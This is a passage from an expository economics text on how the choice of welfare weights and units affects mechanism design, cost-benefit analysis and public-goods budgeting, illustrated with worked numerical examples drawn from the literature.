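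Truthfulness does not require equal weights. The organiser may multiply each voter's numbers in the second column by any positive weight that she fixes before the vote, as in weighted VCG. If voter 2 lives in a poor district and the town gives that district double weight, the tax falls to 3.59 dollars and the split becomes 36/64. *Redistributive allocation mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2024) gives each agent a publicly observed label, on which the welfare weights may depend.

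### Willingness to pay as a neutral measure

Many economists would defend weighting everyone's dollars equally as the neutral choice. If the sum of everyone's willingness to pay for a project is positive, those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Such a project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, even if no compensation is paid.

Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, reviews the arguments for the test. One is that different people win and lose from different projects, so in the long run nearly everyone gains. Aanund Hylland, Richard Zeckhauser and Louis Kaplow make a stronger argument based on taxes. Suppose the government pairs a project with a change in income taxes that leaves everyone exactly as well off as before. If people work as much as before, the revenue left over equals the sum of their willingness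 to pay, net of costs. When that sum is positive, the government can cut everyone's taxes a little and make everyone better off. But it cannot use an income tax to charge different amounts to two people who earn the same and want different things, such as a parent who wants better schools and a neighbour who never uses them.

Brekke shows how much the unit can matter in such a case. In his example, a materialist's utility is 100 times her money plus the quality of the environment, and an environmentalist's utility is her money plus 100 times that quality. A project costs each of them 1 dollar and improves the environment by 1 unit.

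| Net benefit | Materialist | Environmentalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | −0.99 | 99 | about 49 |
| In units of environmental quality | −99 | 0.99 | about −49 |

The project passes in dollars even if only 1 percent of the population are environmentalists, but fails in environmental units even if 99 percent are. Neither person is richer than the other, so income doesn't explain the reversal. Brekke (1997) writes in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis* that using money as the unit favours "those who value money the least".

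Brekke also reworked a survey in which 1,852 people stated what they would pay to halve car emissions. The average was 685 kroner. When he added up benefits in environmental units instead, the project was worthwhile only if it cost less than 31 kroner per person. That figure is fragile because it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest answers, and 277 people had answered zero. Brekke assumed they meant a small positive amount. If he had kept the zeros, the figure would have been zero.

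The unit would not matter if people could trade everything freely. Hammitt notes that each person would then buy and sell until her rate of exchange between any two goods matched the market's. Nobody can sell her share of a town's clean air or parks, so people's rates differ. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replies to Brekke that a properly weighted analysis gives the same answer in any unit. This is correct, since changing the weights can always offset a change of unit. But the organiser must still find the proper weights, which Johansson concedes is a formidable problem.

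### Giving more weight to people with less money

The usual objection to summing dollars is about inequality. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, slight gains to two rich people outweigh heavy losses to ninety-nine poor people. In a 2018 draft of *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak and colleagues observe that under the standard model, the designer must choose the outcome that the Kaldor-Hicks test selects. They keep quasi-linear utility for each agent but let the welfare weights differ across agents.

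The designer cannot ask people for their weights, because everyone would claim a high one. What she can use is the average weight of the people who would pay a given amount. Suppose willingness to pay for some good is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars, each unit costs 25 dollars to make, and the average weight falls steadily from 2 for people who would pay nothing to 0 for those who would pay 100. The seller's profit goes back to everyone in equal amounts. In this setting, Dworczak's formula for the best price is

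$$p = 25 + (1 - \Lambda)(100 - p),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the average weight of the people who buy at price $p$. The solution is 50 dollars, twice the cost. Compared with selling at cost, this reduces the total gain from 28.1 to 25 dollars per person but raises the weighted gain from 14.1 to 16.7. In effect, the high price taxes buyers, who tend to be richer, and shares out the money.

A single price is best here because no group's weight is more than twice the average. Above that level, it can be better to also offer a lower price and ration the good at that price by lottery. In their supplement, Dworczak and colleagues explain the number 2 for a designer who buys from poor sellers. If she raises the price without buying more, she has to turn some sellers away at random, which wastes about half of what the higher price would have given them. Raising the price is therefore worthwhile only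 if the sellers value a dollar at least twice as much as the people who supply it.

All this depends on why some people would pay more than others. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) models a buyer by her taste for the good and her income. If those who would pay more are mainly richer, their weights should be lower. If they mainly like the good more, the people paying a high price may need money just as much as everyone else. *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution* shows that demand does not reveal the features of the population that the designer needs to know, but that the designer can recover them by also observing a measure of quality that varies for unrelated reasons.

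A theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz supports leaving inequality to the tax system if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences satisfy a separability condition. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) extends the theorem to people with different tastes. Goods markets should then be left alone if there are no income effects, the government's wish to redistribute depends only on people's earning ability, and ability and taste are uncorrelated. The conclusion fails if any of these conditions is not met. Governments may also be unable to hand out cash freely, a case that *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) considers.

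### Pareto efficiency and the product rule

An organiser who does not want to compare people can still require Pareto efficiency, but this rules out little. If the three budget voters cannot pay one another, the efficient budgets are those that would be the favourite of a voter whose type is some weighted average of theirs. These include each voter's own favourite, so the tax can range from 2.37 to 6.25 dollars and the schools' share from 0 to 70 percent. All three budgets in the table of scales are efficient. A tax of 10 dollars is not, because everyone would prefer 6.25 with the same split.

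Maximizing the product of people's utilities, as in partial allocation, selects one efficient outcome, and rescaling anyone's utility doesn't change it. But each person's utility needs a zero point. When people divide apples and pears, zero is the utility of getting nothing. With logarithmic benefits, a town that spends nothing gives everyone a utility of minus infinity, so the organiser has to measure gains relative to some existing budget.

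That choice matters more than the choice of scale did. If the town now has a tax of 1 dollar and a 50/50 split, the product of the voters' gains is largest at a tax of about 3.61 dollars and a split of 37/63. If the town now has a tax of 9 dollars and the same split, the product is largest at 4.81 dollars and 56/44. Voter 1 has little to gain from leaving a high-tax budget, and the product rule gives more weight to small gains, so the result moves towards her favourite.

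The product also depends on more than each voter's ranking of budgets. Squaring one voter's gains would leave her ranking unchanged but double her influence.

### When the distribution of money does not matter

For some preferences, the organiser can find the efficient amount of a public good without comparing anyone. Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, identified them. Let $Y$ be the amount of the public good and $X_i$ the money that person $i$ has left for herself. Under some regularity conditions, the efficient amount is the same however people divide the remaining money if and only if everyone's preferences fit the form

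$$U_i = A(Y)\,X_i + B_i(Y).$$

The function $B_i$ may differ from person to person, but $A$ must be the same for all. Quasi-linear utility is the case where $A$ is always 1. The utilities add up to $A(Y)\sum_i X_i + \sum_i B_i(Y)$, which depends on the total amount of private money but not on who has it.

The neighbours who bought 12 trees fit this form, with $A(Y) = Y$ and $B_i = 0$. Ruth had 168 dollars left and would pay 14 for one more tree, while Ines had 72 left and would pay 6. If Ruth gives Ines 100 dollars, Ruth would pay 5.67 dollars for one more tree and Ines would pay 14.33. Their income effects cancel, so the two amounts still add up to 20 and 12 trees are still efficient.

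If the organiser knows $A$, she can also keep reports honest by dividing VCG payments by $A(Y)$, just as she could correct for Ruth's slopes when she knew them.

In *Allocation and Distribution* (1998), Bergstrom gives an example where the effects do not cancel. Claude's utility is $X_C Y^2$ and Dorothy's is $X_D Y$. They have 100 dollars between them, and each unit of the public good costs 1 dollar. Claude would pay $2X_C/Y$ for one more unit and Dorothy $X_D/Y$. Setting the sum equal to the price gives

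$$Y = 50 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_C.$$

If Claude and Dorothy are to have equal amounts left, they should spend $60 on the public good and keep $20 each. If Claude is to have twice as much left as Dorothy, they should spend $62.50. They can't determine how much to spend without first deciding how well off each of them should be.

Even for preferences of the right form, the result assumes that everyone keeps some private money. Bergstrom considers two people with 3 dollars between them, each with utility $X_i + \sqrt{Y}$. The efficient amount is $Y = 1$ as long as both have money left. But if one of them controls all 3 dollars and cares only about herself, she spends just 25 cents on the public good, and this is also efficient because no change would help the other person without hurting her. Kleinberg, Ma and Weiss (2012) prove in *On strong independence of allocative efficiency from distribution*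 that the result also holds in such extreme cases only if everyone has the same utility function, $A(Y)X_i$.

Quasi-linear preferences are the easiest case, but they are unrealistic. Bergstrom points out that they imply rich towns want the same public goods as poor ones, which the evidence strongly contradicts.

The budget voters are in the same position as Claude and Dorothy. With the tax of 4.05 dollars and the 46/54 split, the three voters together would pay exactly 1 dollar for another dollar of spending on either parks or schools. If voter 2 took over 1 dollar of voter 1's tax, the three would together pay 1.02 dollars for another dollar of parks but 0.92 dollars for another dollar of schools. The town therefore cannot settle the budget first and decide afterwards who should pay for it.
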